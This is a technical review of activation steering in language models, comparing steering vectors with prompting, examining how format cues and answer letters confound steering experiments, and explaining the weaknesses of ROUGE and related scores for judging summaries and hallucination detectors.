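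Examples and instructions also seem to work through partly different attention heads. Of the 20 most important heads for each, only four were the same in the 8-billion-parameter models and seven in the 3-billion-parameter ones. Adding both kinds of vector together usually worked better than adding either alone. Some of this benefit came from stronger steering, since for some models adding one vector twice worked about as well. A function vector therefore seems to capture how a particular kind of prompt sets up a task, and may leave out information that another kind supplies.

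One result comes closer to something that prompting can't do, which is to give one model some of another's ability to follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues took instruction vectors from models with the extra training and added them to the original versions. In three of these, accuracy rose nearly to the level that the vectors had reached in the trained models. But those three may not have needed the vectors, because they already scored between 58% and 82% with a written instruction.

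### Results on 36 models

Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, using 11 tasks such as antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. They compared each model's accuracy with a vector to its accuracy with five examples in the prompt.

They tuned the function vectors generously, trying every layer, eight numbers of heads and eight strengths, and kept the best score. For a model with 32 layers, that is 2,048 combinations. The table gives the share of model-task pairs in which the vector recovered at least a given part of the five-example accuracy.

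| Method | At least half | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, standard settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

Even after the search, the function vector matched a prompt with five examples in only 28% of cases, and in about a quarter of cases it recovered less than half of the examples' benefit. These figures probably overstate how well steering works, and Da Silva and colleagues call their estimate optimistic. Each function vector came from prompts with ten examples, and with only 50 test words per task, the best result from so many attempts will be partly due to luck.

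They found few rules for predicting where the vectors would work. Translation from English was hard to steer in many models. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Further training after pretraining helped function vectors on average but hurt task vectors. In one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the capitals vector had no useful effect until it combined 128 attention heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's total. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a few heads perform the task.

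All of this concerns tasks that a few examples can convey. Steering could still do better where examples don't help much, and for a while the Gemini project at Google DeepMind seemed to have found such a case.

### Gemini and TruthfulQA

Turner and Kurzeja wanted to make Google's Gemini models more truthful. They hoped that a vector would beat both prompting and finetuning, need only a few dozen examples, and be quick to update when problems came up. Early signs suggested that difference-in-means vectors, which had done well on Gemini 1.0, did not work on Gemini 1.5. So they trained the vector with BiDPO, which repeatedly adjusts it so that adding it makes the correct answer more likely than the incorrect one, and subtracting it does the reverse.

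They used 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA for training and another 256 for validation. For comparison, they put all 256 training questions with their answers into the prompt. They also trained a LoRA on the same questions. LoRA is a low-compute form of finetuning that learns small additions to a model's weight matrices.

On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector gained 16 points, while the 256-example prompt gained only 4. The LoRA gained slightly more than the vector, 17.8 points, but has many more parameters to train and store. Training the vector for one step on one question gained more than 10 points. Other vectors gained about 11 points while preserving performance on a range of other tests.

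The benefit seemed to extend beyond multiple choice. Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as judge, preferred the steered model's free-form answers to TruthfulQA questions 56.6% of the time. An internal client at Google, with its own use for the model, strongly preferred steering to a system prompt. The vector also seemed to help on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise a made-up answer, and accuracy on one part of the test rose from 25% to 56%. But when the model reasoned step by step, the vector helped only slightly on TruthfulQA and lowered the model's MMLU score.

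The upgrade that ended the project reversed almost every result.

| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| No steering or examples | 74.6% | 75% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| Trained vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |

The vector worked about as well as before, but the gain from prompting rose from 4 points to 20 because the new version of the model was much better at learning from examples. Turner and Kurzeja concluded that the first version had been unusually bad at this. Prompting's final margin of 2.4 points is about six questions out of 256, which is too small to show that prompting was better, but steering had lost its earlier lead of about 12 points.

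The other results also became less favorable to steering. The vector now made free-form answers slightly worse, which the researchers confirmed by rating pairs of answers without knowing which were steered. The internal client received a new vector for the new model but strongly preferred the system prompt. Training on a single question no longer produced a reliable gain. Vectors designed to preserve other abilities transferred to other tests somewhat less well than a prompt with 32 TruthfulQA examples.

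The HaluEval result came from a data error that had swapped the correct and incorrect answers, so the model scored points for getting questions wrong. If every question had two options, the apparent rise from 25% to 56% was a fall from 75% to 44%. After finding the error, Turner and Kurzeja concluded that the vectors had at best left performance on HaluEval unchanged.

They also came to doubt the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, which they judged to be a low-quality test. The vector might have taught the model to spot simple patterns in the options without affecting its honesty. The gain from a single training question is consistent with this, since a model can't learn the facts behind hundreds of questions from one example, but it could learn to choose a certain kind of answer. If so, the vector's early lead and the prompt's later one are both weak evidence about truthfulness.

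In their post, the two researchers call the result "largely negative" and credit Ryan Greenblatt, a sceptic, with having expected it more than Turner did. They still saw promise in conditional steering, which applies a vector only to some inputs. The free-form ratings and the client's change of mind are the more persuasive evidence because they don't depend on multiple-choice options, but this evidence covers only two versions of one model family.

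### How often a vector pushes the wrong way

Average accuracy can also hide how steering affects individual answers. In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues found that vectors that worked on average often had little effect on a particular input, or had the opposite of the intended effect. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) repeats the measurement on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using 36 sets of questions about personality, political and ethical attitudes, and potentially dangerous behaviour. Each question has two answers, one of which matches the target behaviour.

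The measure uses logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities:

m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

If steering makes m larger, it has pushed the model in the intended direction. For each set of questions, the experimenters made a difference-in-means vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering made m smaller on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst.

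A push in the wrong direction doesn't necessarily change the answer, because a small fall in m makes no visible difference when the model strongly favours one option. The one-third figure therefore describes how consistent the vector's effect is, and steering may spoil a much smaller share of answers. The experiments also didn't measure how often a written instruction pushes the same answers the wrong way. Instructions fail too, so this result alone can't show that prompting is more reliable.

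How closely the training pairs agree in direction explains some of the variation. Each pair contributes one difference to the average that forms the vector, and the average represents these differences well if they mostly point the same way. If two pairs differ by (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average is (2, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If the pairs instead differ by (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, because most of what separates the two answers in each pair cancels out. In the experiment, sets with higher similarity had larger steering effects and fewer pushes in the wrong direction.

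It also helps if the two groups of activations are well separated along the vector. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends the same experiments, measures this as

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

The means and variances are those of the activations' positions along the vector, with plus marking examples that show the behaviour and minus marking those that don't. Behaviours with a high d′, meaning that the two groups hardly overlap, were easier to steer. Where the groups overlap, adding the same vector may work for one input and not another.

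More data of the same kind is unlikely to solve the problem. Braun found that, for most behaviours, a vector made from about 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one made from 500. Changing the type of source prompt didn't solve it either. The vectors from the seven types tested pointed in quite different directions, with similarities as low as 0.07, yet they tended to fail on the same behaviours. Braun's explanation is that some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction in the model's activations, so no fixed vector can capture them well. Both measures come from the training examples alone, so a researcher can use them to spot an unpromising behaviour before steering.

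## When the format of the test prompt gives the task away

A test prompt can make a vector look better than it is by containing too little information for any model to do well, as the bare query "Egypt" does, or by revealing the task through its format. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a vector makes a model summarise, and ends every test prompt with "Summary:". The model may write a summary because of that word, regardless of the vector. Arrows between inputs and outputs or a question-and-answer layout can have the same effect. These format cues let a model infer the task without an instruction, and a researcher who overlooks them may credit the vector with their effect.

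### "TL;DR:"

The best-known format cue is "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read"), which internet users write before a short version of a long post. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2, OpenAI's researchers put it after news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They had the model write 100 tokens and kept the first three sentences as the summary. The prompt contained no instruction and no examples. These are the average scores on ROUGE, the word-overlap measure:

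| Summary | Average ROUGE |
|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 31.55 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without "TL;DR:" | 15.03 |

The cue raised GPT-2's score by 6.4 points. If a steering experiment had included it only in the steered prompts, a vector that did nothing would have appeared to produce the same gain. The cue shifted GPT-2's output towards summaries, but the summaries barely beat random sentences and often confused details such as the number of cars in a crash.

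### Wrong labels in the right layout

Worked examples contain format cues too. An example pairs an input with the right output, but it also shows what inputs look like, which outputs are possible and how the two are laid out. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested how much each of these matters. They gave models 16 examples with randomly chosen labels, so a positive review might be labelled "negative". They used up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, and models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters. For nearly all the models, random labels lowered scores by at most 5 points compared with correct ones.

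Even when every label was wrong, GPT-J kept 97% of the examples' benefit on multiple-choice tasks, though its classification performance fell by nearly 10%. Other changes often lowered performance more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input in the usual way.

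This is probably because the models already knew these tasks from training. A few reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification, and the model can then classify the new review without learning anything from which label goes with which review. This wouldn't work for a rule the model had never seen.

Results on newer models are mixed. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels of audio clips in prompts for Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal, two models that accept audio. The models kept to the required output format as often as before, which suggests that they learned it from the examples whether or not the labels were correct. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) swapped the labels, marking every positive review negative, and concluded that small models cannot learn to flip their answers. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) describes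 the opposite problem, in which the examples' labels override meaning. Researchers therefore have to measure how much of the examples' benefit comes from format for each model and task.

Shuffling does more harm when the model must produce a word of its own. In the main function-vector tests by Todd and colleagues, GPT-J scored only 39.1% with shuffled examples, still far above its 5.5% on the bare query. A shuffled translation prompt still has English words on the left and French words on the right, which leaves little doubt about the task.

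### Format inside the vector

A format cue can affect an experiment even if it is missing from the test prompt, because researchers make vectors by running the model on other prompts with their own format. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) made function vectors for seven concepts, such as antonyms and plurals, separately from open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even across concepts. Vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles.

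They then gave the model a prompt that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of English-to-French translation and ended with the word "salty". Without steering, the model's favourite continuation was the start of the French translation. Each antonym vector raised the probability of a different token most:

| Source of the antonym vector | Token with the largest gain | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" | 56 points |
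| Open-ended, French | "su", as in "sucré" (sweet) | 31 points |
| Multiple choice, English | an opening bracket | 53 points |

The multiple-choice vector made the model start a lettered option, although the test prompt had no options. Opiełka and colleagues also made vectors from a different set of attention heads, chosen because their outputs were similar for the same concept in every format. Even the multiple-choice version of these vectors raised "sweet" by 35 points. When the source and test formats matched, though, their effect was somewhat weaker than that of the first vectors.

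Vectors that point in different directions can still steer about equally well, as Braun found when comparing vectors from seven prompt types. But if part of a vector represents a prompt's layout, the vector may do well on tests with that layout and badly on tests without it.

Function vectors can pick up the layout of the prompt they are extracted from. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors from different tokens of a prompt with eight examples and found that effective ones tended to appear only at the colons just before the answers. The colon is itself a format cue, and the activations there also reflect everything else in the prompt.

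### The point where the answer begins

*Where Steering Signals Come From* tested whether this point is also the best source of vectors for open-ended behaviour. The experimenters used three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 20 targets in four families: mentioning a given thing (such as dogs), adopting a style (such as heavy use of emoji), refusing, and talking nonsense. They varied which text they took activations from and which tokens they read them at. A model judge counted an answer as a success if it was readable and showed the target behaviour.

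The average success rate was highest, at 47.6%, with activations from the last token of a prompt that requested the behaviour, before the model had answered. It was lowest, at 19.8%, with activations averaged over a finished answer, even though the answer was full of emoji and the prompt was not. A possible explanation is that steering needs activations from when the model is about to produce the behaviour, and those from a finished answer are less useful.

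This explanation may account for part of the 42.6% success rate reached by averaging over the prompt and answer together, because these vectors partly pointed in the same direction as those from just before the answer. When the experimenters removed that component, success fell by 8 to 22 points, depending on the model. They also tried 16 short-answer tasks, such as antonyms, in which the model has nothing left to do once it has answered. On these tasks, activations from before the answer worked far better than an average that included the answer.

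The state just before an answer also contains information that has nothing to do with the target, such as the chat layout and the subject of the last question. To remove it, the experimenters used what they call tail subtraction. For the target "dogs", the full prompt had an instruction to mention dogs, three examples that did so, and a final question with an unfinished reply: "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The tail was the final question and unfinished reply alone. The vector is

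v = average of (activation on the full prompt − activation on its tail)

with both activations read at the last token. The two were similar to begin with, with cosine similarities between 0.55 and 0.82, so much of the original signal was shared prompt content. Removing it helped a good deal:

| Model | Average activation alone | Difference in means | Tail subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 28.8% | 60.1% | 86.3% |
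| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 34.8% | 54.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 72.5% |

These are the best scores from a search over layers and strengths, so they are probably too high in absolute terms. When the experimenters chose the settings on other questions, vectors from just before the answer still beat those from finished answers. The study compares vectors only with one another, so it doesn't show that any of them beats a prompt.

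### Vectors that follow the answer letter

Steering results on multiple-choice questions can depend on the answer format as well as the target behaviour. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) made vectors from questions with options A and B. They randomised which letter marked the target behaviour, so that the difference between the letters should cancel out. Yet in tests on 40 datasets, steering often worked much better when the target answer had one of the two letters. The favoured letter was B for one corrigibility dataset and A for one about self-awareness. Questions with "Yes" and "No" answers showed a similar bias, usually towards "Yes".

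This concerns how far steering moves the answer, not the model's ordinary preference for one letter. Suppose a vector raises the target answer's score by 3 when it is option B and by 1 when it is option A. In a balanced test, the average gain is 2, which hides the difference. Tan and colleagues had already balanced their training data, so balancing can't fix this. For some datasets, the letter or the "Yes"/"No" wording explained a large part of the variation between questions, but for others most of it remained unexplained.

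Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested more directly whether a vector represents a letter or its meaning. They used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They made vectors from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters meant. A vector built to favour "expected" should now favour whichever letter means "expected" if it represents the meaning, but should still favour C if it represents the letter.

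The numbers below are averages over four models. They measure how far steering shifted each model's preference, in log-probability, beyond the effect of random vectors of the same size.

| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Shift towards the old letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
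| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The two explanations predict the same result under the original lettering, so the shift of 4.63 looks like successful steering. With every other lettering, the vectors' effect tracked the old letter more than the meaning, and in two cases they pushed the model away from the intended answer.

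The effect came almost entirely from activations at the end of the prompt. When Gao and colleagues took activations from before the answer options appeared, the shift towards the old letter fell by 98%. The best place to find a steering signal may therefore also be where it is most mixed with format. Filtering out the format may not be enough, since removing the part of the vector that affected the letters did not make the vector follow the meaning more.

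On a dataset that labels actions as bad, OK or good, however, the vectors followed the meaning under all five new letterings. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the vectors followed the letter in three models and the meaning in Qwen. Gao and colleagues also tested published Llama 2 vectors on open-ended questions. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but did not clearly increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy vector worked only in free text.

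### Controls

Each of the following controls rules out a different explanation for a steered model's success.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The format with no vector | The format alone produces the result |
| The vector with no format | The vector works only with help from the format |
| Shuffled labels, no vector | The layout and vocabulary of the examples are enough |
| A random vector of equal size | Any disturbance of that size would do |
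| Another task's vector | Any task vector would do, perhaps by encouraging a one-word answer |
| A changed template | The vector depends on one particular layout |

A good shuffled prompt changes only how inputs and answers are paired. The English–Spanish prompts in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) keep the same words and final query and reassign only the translations. The prompts still reveal that the answers are in Spanish, so they can't serve as a test with no task information.

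A random vector is an easy control to beat, because a random direction is unlikely to correspond to anything the model uses. Another task's vector is harder to beat if it comes from the same layout, because it will contain much of the same format information, as the 0.90 similarity in Llama 3.1 70B suggests. If a capitals vector does no better on capitals than an antonym vector, there is little evidence that it contains information specific to capitals.

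Changing the template works only if the new template doesn't reveal the task in another way. Todd and colleagues tried 20 new templates on GPT-J. With no examples in the prompt, the vectors raised average accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%, compared with 57.5% in the original template. The vectors still helped, but results varied a good deal between templates.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, ran a much larger test, with 12 tasks, eight templates for each task and six models. Moving a vector to a new template often made little difference. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by less than 10 points for antonyms, plurals and past tenses, and by about 18 points for translation into Spanish. But every template named its task, as in "The opposite of hot is" or "antonym(hot) =". Nadaf did this to avoid a flaw in an earlier study, in which different tasks shared templates. As a result, the prompt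 was already a short instruction even without a vector. Steering tended to work on the tasks that the models did well without it, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87.

The vectors still added 25 to 41 points on average, so the templates can't explain everything. Part of the gain may have come from changing the form of the answers. Nadaf made each vector by subtracting activations on prompts without examples from activations on prompts with them. Both kinds of prompt named the task, so the difference may largely represent what examples add, such as the habit of answering immediately with one word. That habit would raise the score because most tasks allowed the model only five tokens.

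Written instructions need a different control, since they have no labels to shuffle. To find the attention heads that carry an instruction, Davidson and colleagues needed prompts with the same general properties but no information about the task. They tried three kinds:

- strings of tokens that the model considered about as probable as the instruction, but that had nothing to do with the task;
- passages of ordinary text from Wikipedia, with about the same length and probability as the instruction;
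- instructions for other tasks, matched in the same way.

The random-looking strings control for little more than length and probability, and the passages also control for natural language. Another task's instruction is the strictest control because it keeps the form of a request. If inserting a head's output into that prompt still helps, the head must contribute more than the information that a request was made. But the three controls yielded nearly the same heads, so Davidson and colleagues averaged the results.

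Davidson and colleagues then tested the finished vectors on bare queries, which are shorter than any of these prompts and contain no instruction. The vectors therefore had to work in a setting unlike the one used to choose their heads. The researchers suggest that this is one reason instruction vectors performed worse than example vectors, which they tested on the same kind of shuffled prompt they had used to choose the heads.

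### Separating the two effects

The first two controls in the table are most useful together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher tests a summarising vector on 100 articles under four conditions and counts the acceptable summaries:

| Invented example | Article alone | Article + "Summary:" |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 10 | 60 |
| Vector | 20 | 90 |

Comparing 90 with 10 would credit the vector with 80 extra summaries. But the cue alone adds 50 and the vector alone adds 10. The remaining 20 are the interaction, which is the vector's effect with the cue minus its effect without it:

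(90 − 60) − (20 − 10) = 20

These 20 summaries need both the cue and the vector, so they can't be credited to either alone. It would be accurate to report that the vector adds 10 summaries without the cue and 30 with it. If there were no interaction, the vector would add the same number in both cases.

The results from Todd and colleagues fill the same four cells, with shuffled examples as the format. For GPT-J, the bare query scored 5.5%. Shuffled examples alone added 33.6 points, and the vector alone added 52. Together they reached 90.8%, almost exactly the sum, so the interaction was close to zero. The interaction was +7.8 points for GPT-NeoX and −31.4 for Llama 2 70B. Llama's had to be negative because adding the separate gains would have given an impossible 128%, so the negative figure doesn't mean that the examples and the vector interfered with each other.

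This design separates the vector's effect from the format's, but it doesn't compare steering with a good prompt. In the invented example, the researcher would also need to test the prompt "Summarise this article in one sentence". If that produced 95 acceptable summaries, prompting would outperform steering, even though the vector has a real effect.

### When both methods share the cue

Many steering experiments change only the style of an answer, and in these a format cue may be harmless. Suppose a researcher compares a formality vector with an instruction to be formal, and both models receive an article followed by "Summary:". The cue sets the task for both and doesn't mention formality, so it can't explain why one model's summaries are more formal than the other's. The risk is even lower in the tests in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, because the questions had nothing to do with the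 target behaviour and their layout couldn't have hinted at dogs or emoji.

This reply is sound but incomplete, because a cue can affect style as well as indicate the task. "Summary:" probably encourages short, neutral prose, which would help a formal tone and hinder an exuberant one. If it makes nearly every summary formal, both methods will score close to the maximum and the test won't distinguish them. The vector may also depend on the cue more than the instruction does, particularly if the researcher made it from prompts that ended in "Summary:". If so, repeating part of the test with another cue, or none, should make the steered summaries lose more of their formality than the prompted ones.

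## What ROUGE and other word-overlap scores can show

Unlike a short answer, which is usually right or wrong, a summary can be good or bad in several ways, so a reader or a formula has to score it. For two decades the usual formula has been ROUGE, which measures how closely a text follows the wording of a reference text. *References Matter* (2025) surveyed recent conference papers on summarisation and found that 79% used ROUGE. It can be a fair way to compare two methods if both have had the same chance to learn the reference wording, but in comparisons of steering with prompting, one method has often had more chance than the other.

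### How the scores work

ROUGE-1 compares single words and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of adjacent words. The overlap is the number of words (or pairs) that the two texts have in common. Repeating a word doesn't help, because if "the" appears once in the reference, a text with five of them gets credit for one. Three numbers follow from the overlap:

precision = overlap / number of words in the text

recall = overlap / number of words in the reference

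F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The last formula simplifies to 2 × overlap / (words in the text + words in the reference). ROUGE-L uses the same formulas but replaces the overlap with the length of the longest common subsequence. This is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

Suppose the reference is "the bank raised interest rates on Monday". These are the F1 scores of two possible outputs:

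| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "on Monday the bank cut interest rates" (false) | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| "borrowing costs went up at the start of the week" (true) | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |

The false sentence shares six of its seven words with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 6/7. Its ROUGE-L score is lower because ROUGE-L uses the longest series of shared words in the same order, which is only "the bank interest rates" once "on Monday" moves to the front. ROUGE-L penalises this harmless change of order, but neither score gives special weight to the word that makes the sentence false. The true sentence shares only one "the" with the reference.

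Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in 2004 to score automatic summaries. Its focus on recall suited the summarisation contests of the time, which set a maximum length. In one 2004 task the limit was 665 bytes, or roughly 100 words, so a system couldn't improve its recall by writing more. When length isn't limited, the score also needs to account for precision, and researchers now often report F1, which combines the two.

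BLEU, an older score designed for machine translation, is based on precision and has a separate penalty for texts that are too short. It normally multiplies the precision for sequences of one, two, three and four words, so a text with no matching four-word sequence scores zero, as both outputs in the table would. Researchers therefore usually calculate BLEU over a whole test set.

BERTScore compares tokens by similarity instead of requiring exact matches. It uses BERT, a small language model, to turn each token into a vector that depends on its context, then matches each token in one text to the most similar token in the other. This should raise the true sentence's score, because "borrowing costs" means much the same as "interest rates". But "raised" and "cut" also appear in similar contexts, so BERTScore may not lower the false sentence's score much either.

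### Agreement with human ratings

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) tested these scores on 16 summarisation systems and 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers then ranked the systems by the experts' ratings and by each automatic score, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

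| Score | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.25 means that ROUGE-1 puts two systems in the same order as the experts 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. ROUGE-L matches the experts' order on coherence about 54% of the time.

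ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 did best on consistency, which is surprising because neither uses the article. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the systems copied heavily, and a copied sentence is rarely false. The average length of the copied passages correlated with consistency even more strongly than ROUGE-1 did, with a tau of 0.65. Fabbri and colleagues also computed the scores using 11 references for each article, whereas most datasets have one.

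The original references were not very good. The experts gave them 3.26 for coherence, compared with 4.16 for the first three sentences of the article. Many were bullet points run together, and some included advertisements for other stories, such as "click here for the latest manchester united news", so a system could have matched them more closely by writing worse summaries.

Even with better references, it is unclear what counts as a high score. Schluter (2017), in *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE*, scored human summaries of news stories against other people's summaries of the same stories. The average was 39.9% on ROUGE-1 and 9.4% on ROUGE-2. Algorithms that could see the references and picked sentences from the articles to match them reached 50.5% and 19.6%, so copying the right sentences scored higher than writing a summary. A summary also can't average 100% over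 several references unless they all use the same words.

Small score differences between systems are especially hard to interpret. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) considered only pairs of systems whose automatic scores were as close as they usually are in practice. For these pairs, their best estimate of the correlation between ROUGE and human judgments was near zero.

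Researchers had thought gaps of five points or more were safer to rely on, but this no longer held once models could summarise from an instruction. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) asked GPT-3 to summarise each article in a given number of sentences, without giving it examples. They compared its summaries with those from BRIO, trained on one dataset of articles and reference summaries at a time, and T0, trained on many tasks including summarisation. Three people chose the best summary or summaries of each article.

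| Model | Voted best, CNN | ROUGE-L, CNN | Voted best, BBC | ROUGE-L, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with an instruction | 58% | 24.7 | 57% | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 31.4 | 20% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 28.5 | 30% | 35.8 |

On BBC articles, BRIO scored 20 points higher than GPT-3 on ROUGE-L, yet readers chose BRIO's summary as the best far less often. GPT-3 also had the lowest BERTScore on both news sources. Goyal and colleagues collected new articles for the readers in case GPT-3 had seen the old ones in training, so the votes and the scores come from different articles. The readers also often disagreed, and all three preferred GPT-3 on fewer than 30% of the articles. But neither the change of articles nor the disagreement could easily explain such a large reversal.

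A more likely explanation is that BRIO and T0 had learned to produce text like the references. T0's training data included three of the four datasets that Goyal and colleagues used for scoring. Its ROUGE-L score was higher than GPT-3's on those three and slightly lower on the fourth.

### Results on newer models

*References Matter* repeated the comparison between automatic scores and people's ratings for four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Three master's students in computational linguistics rated the models' summaries of 48 documents from 12 genres, along with five human summaries of each document, without knowing which were which. The correlations were weak or absent. The students usually rated the models' summaries above the human ones, and named Claude's the best 17% of the time, against 9% for the average human summary. If the text being scored is better than the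 reference, closeness to the reference is a poor measure of quality, and this problem should get worse as models improve.

ROUGE scores also depend a good deal on the choice of reference. On the SummEval articles, the ROUGE-1 score of a human summary varied by about 35 points depending on which person had written it, while the scores of all the models fell within a range of less than 20 points. The experimenters also ranked the models 100 times, each time with randomly picked references. With one reference per document, the rankings from ROUGE and BLEU often disagreed, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Scores based more on meaning gave steadier rankings. A small lead in ROUGE may therefore depend on who wrote the references.

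Automatic scores can match human judgment even less well on specialist text. *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (2023) found that these scores often ranked systems in roughly the opposite order to people.

Some of the disagreement between automatic scores and human ratings comes from the raters. In *SummEval*, crowd workers' ratings had almost no correlation with experts' ratings, and the experts agreed well with one another only after a second round in which they could see each other's scores. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found that the correlation between an automatic score and human ratings depends on how the study collects the ratings. A weak correlation therefore doesn't prove that a score is useless, but it does mean that a higher ROUGE score can't substitute for readers' preferences.

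### Hallucination detectors that tracked length

Relying on ROUGE can also mislead researchers about how well a method works. Hallucination detectors are meant to flag false answers using signals such as the model's uncertainty. To test these detectors, many researchers had labeled an answer false if its ROUGE-L score against the correct answer was below 0.3.

This rule fails on many ordinary answers. If the reference is "Cairo" and the model writes "The capital of Egypt is Cairo", the overlap is one word and F1 is 2 / (6 + 1), or 0.29, so the rule marks the answer as false. With a one-word reference, it rejects every answer of six words or more. A 100-word answer can pass only if the reference has at least 18 words.

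*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested the rule against human judgment on 200 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Both ROUGE and a model judge, GPT-4o mini, caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. But only 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked as wrong really were, compared with 74% for the judge. The experimenters deliberately included answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE would probably do better on an ordinary sample.

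They then retested the detectors with the judge's labels instead of ROUGE's. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random false answer as more likely to be false than a random true one, so 0.5 is chance. One simple detector flags answers made of words to which the model gave low probability. On Mistral's answers to questions from Google searches, its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.58, which removes most of its advantage over chance. (The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, calculated relative to the lower figure.) On Llama 3.1 8B, the same detector's AUROC barely changed, from 0.71 to 0.70, and a few other detectors improved.

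Answer length explains much of this. False answers tended to be longer, and ROUGE marks long answers as false. Several detectors' scores also correlated strongly with length, so those detectors agree with ROUGE for reasons that have little to do with factual accuracy. Duplicating sentences in Mistral's answers raised the ROUGE-based AUROC from 0.85 to as much as 0.96, although it added no information.

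Much of the problem comes from the fixed cut-off. Ranking answers by ROUGE, instead of dividing them at 0.3, separated those the judge considered correct from the rest fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral. BLEU and BERTScore both did worse. ROUGE provides useful information about short factual answers, but a fixed cut-off that ignores length loses some of it.

Adding five examples of the expected answer format to the prompt also changed the results. For one detector on Llama, the difference between ROUGE-based and judge-based AUROC fell from 0.13 to 0.03. *The Illusion of Progress* attributes this partly to answers that looked more like the references. The examples helped less consistently on Mistral, where the difference doubled for one detector.

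### What this does to comparisons of steering with prompting

Suppose a researcher wants one-sentence news summaries and compares three methods: an instruction to summarise the article in one sentence, a prompt with five articles and their reference summaries, and a steering vector computed from the model's activations on 100 reference summaries. The five examples show the model how long the references are, what usually comes first and which words are common in them. The vector may contain some of the same information. The instruction conveys little beyond the number of sentences.

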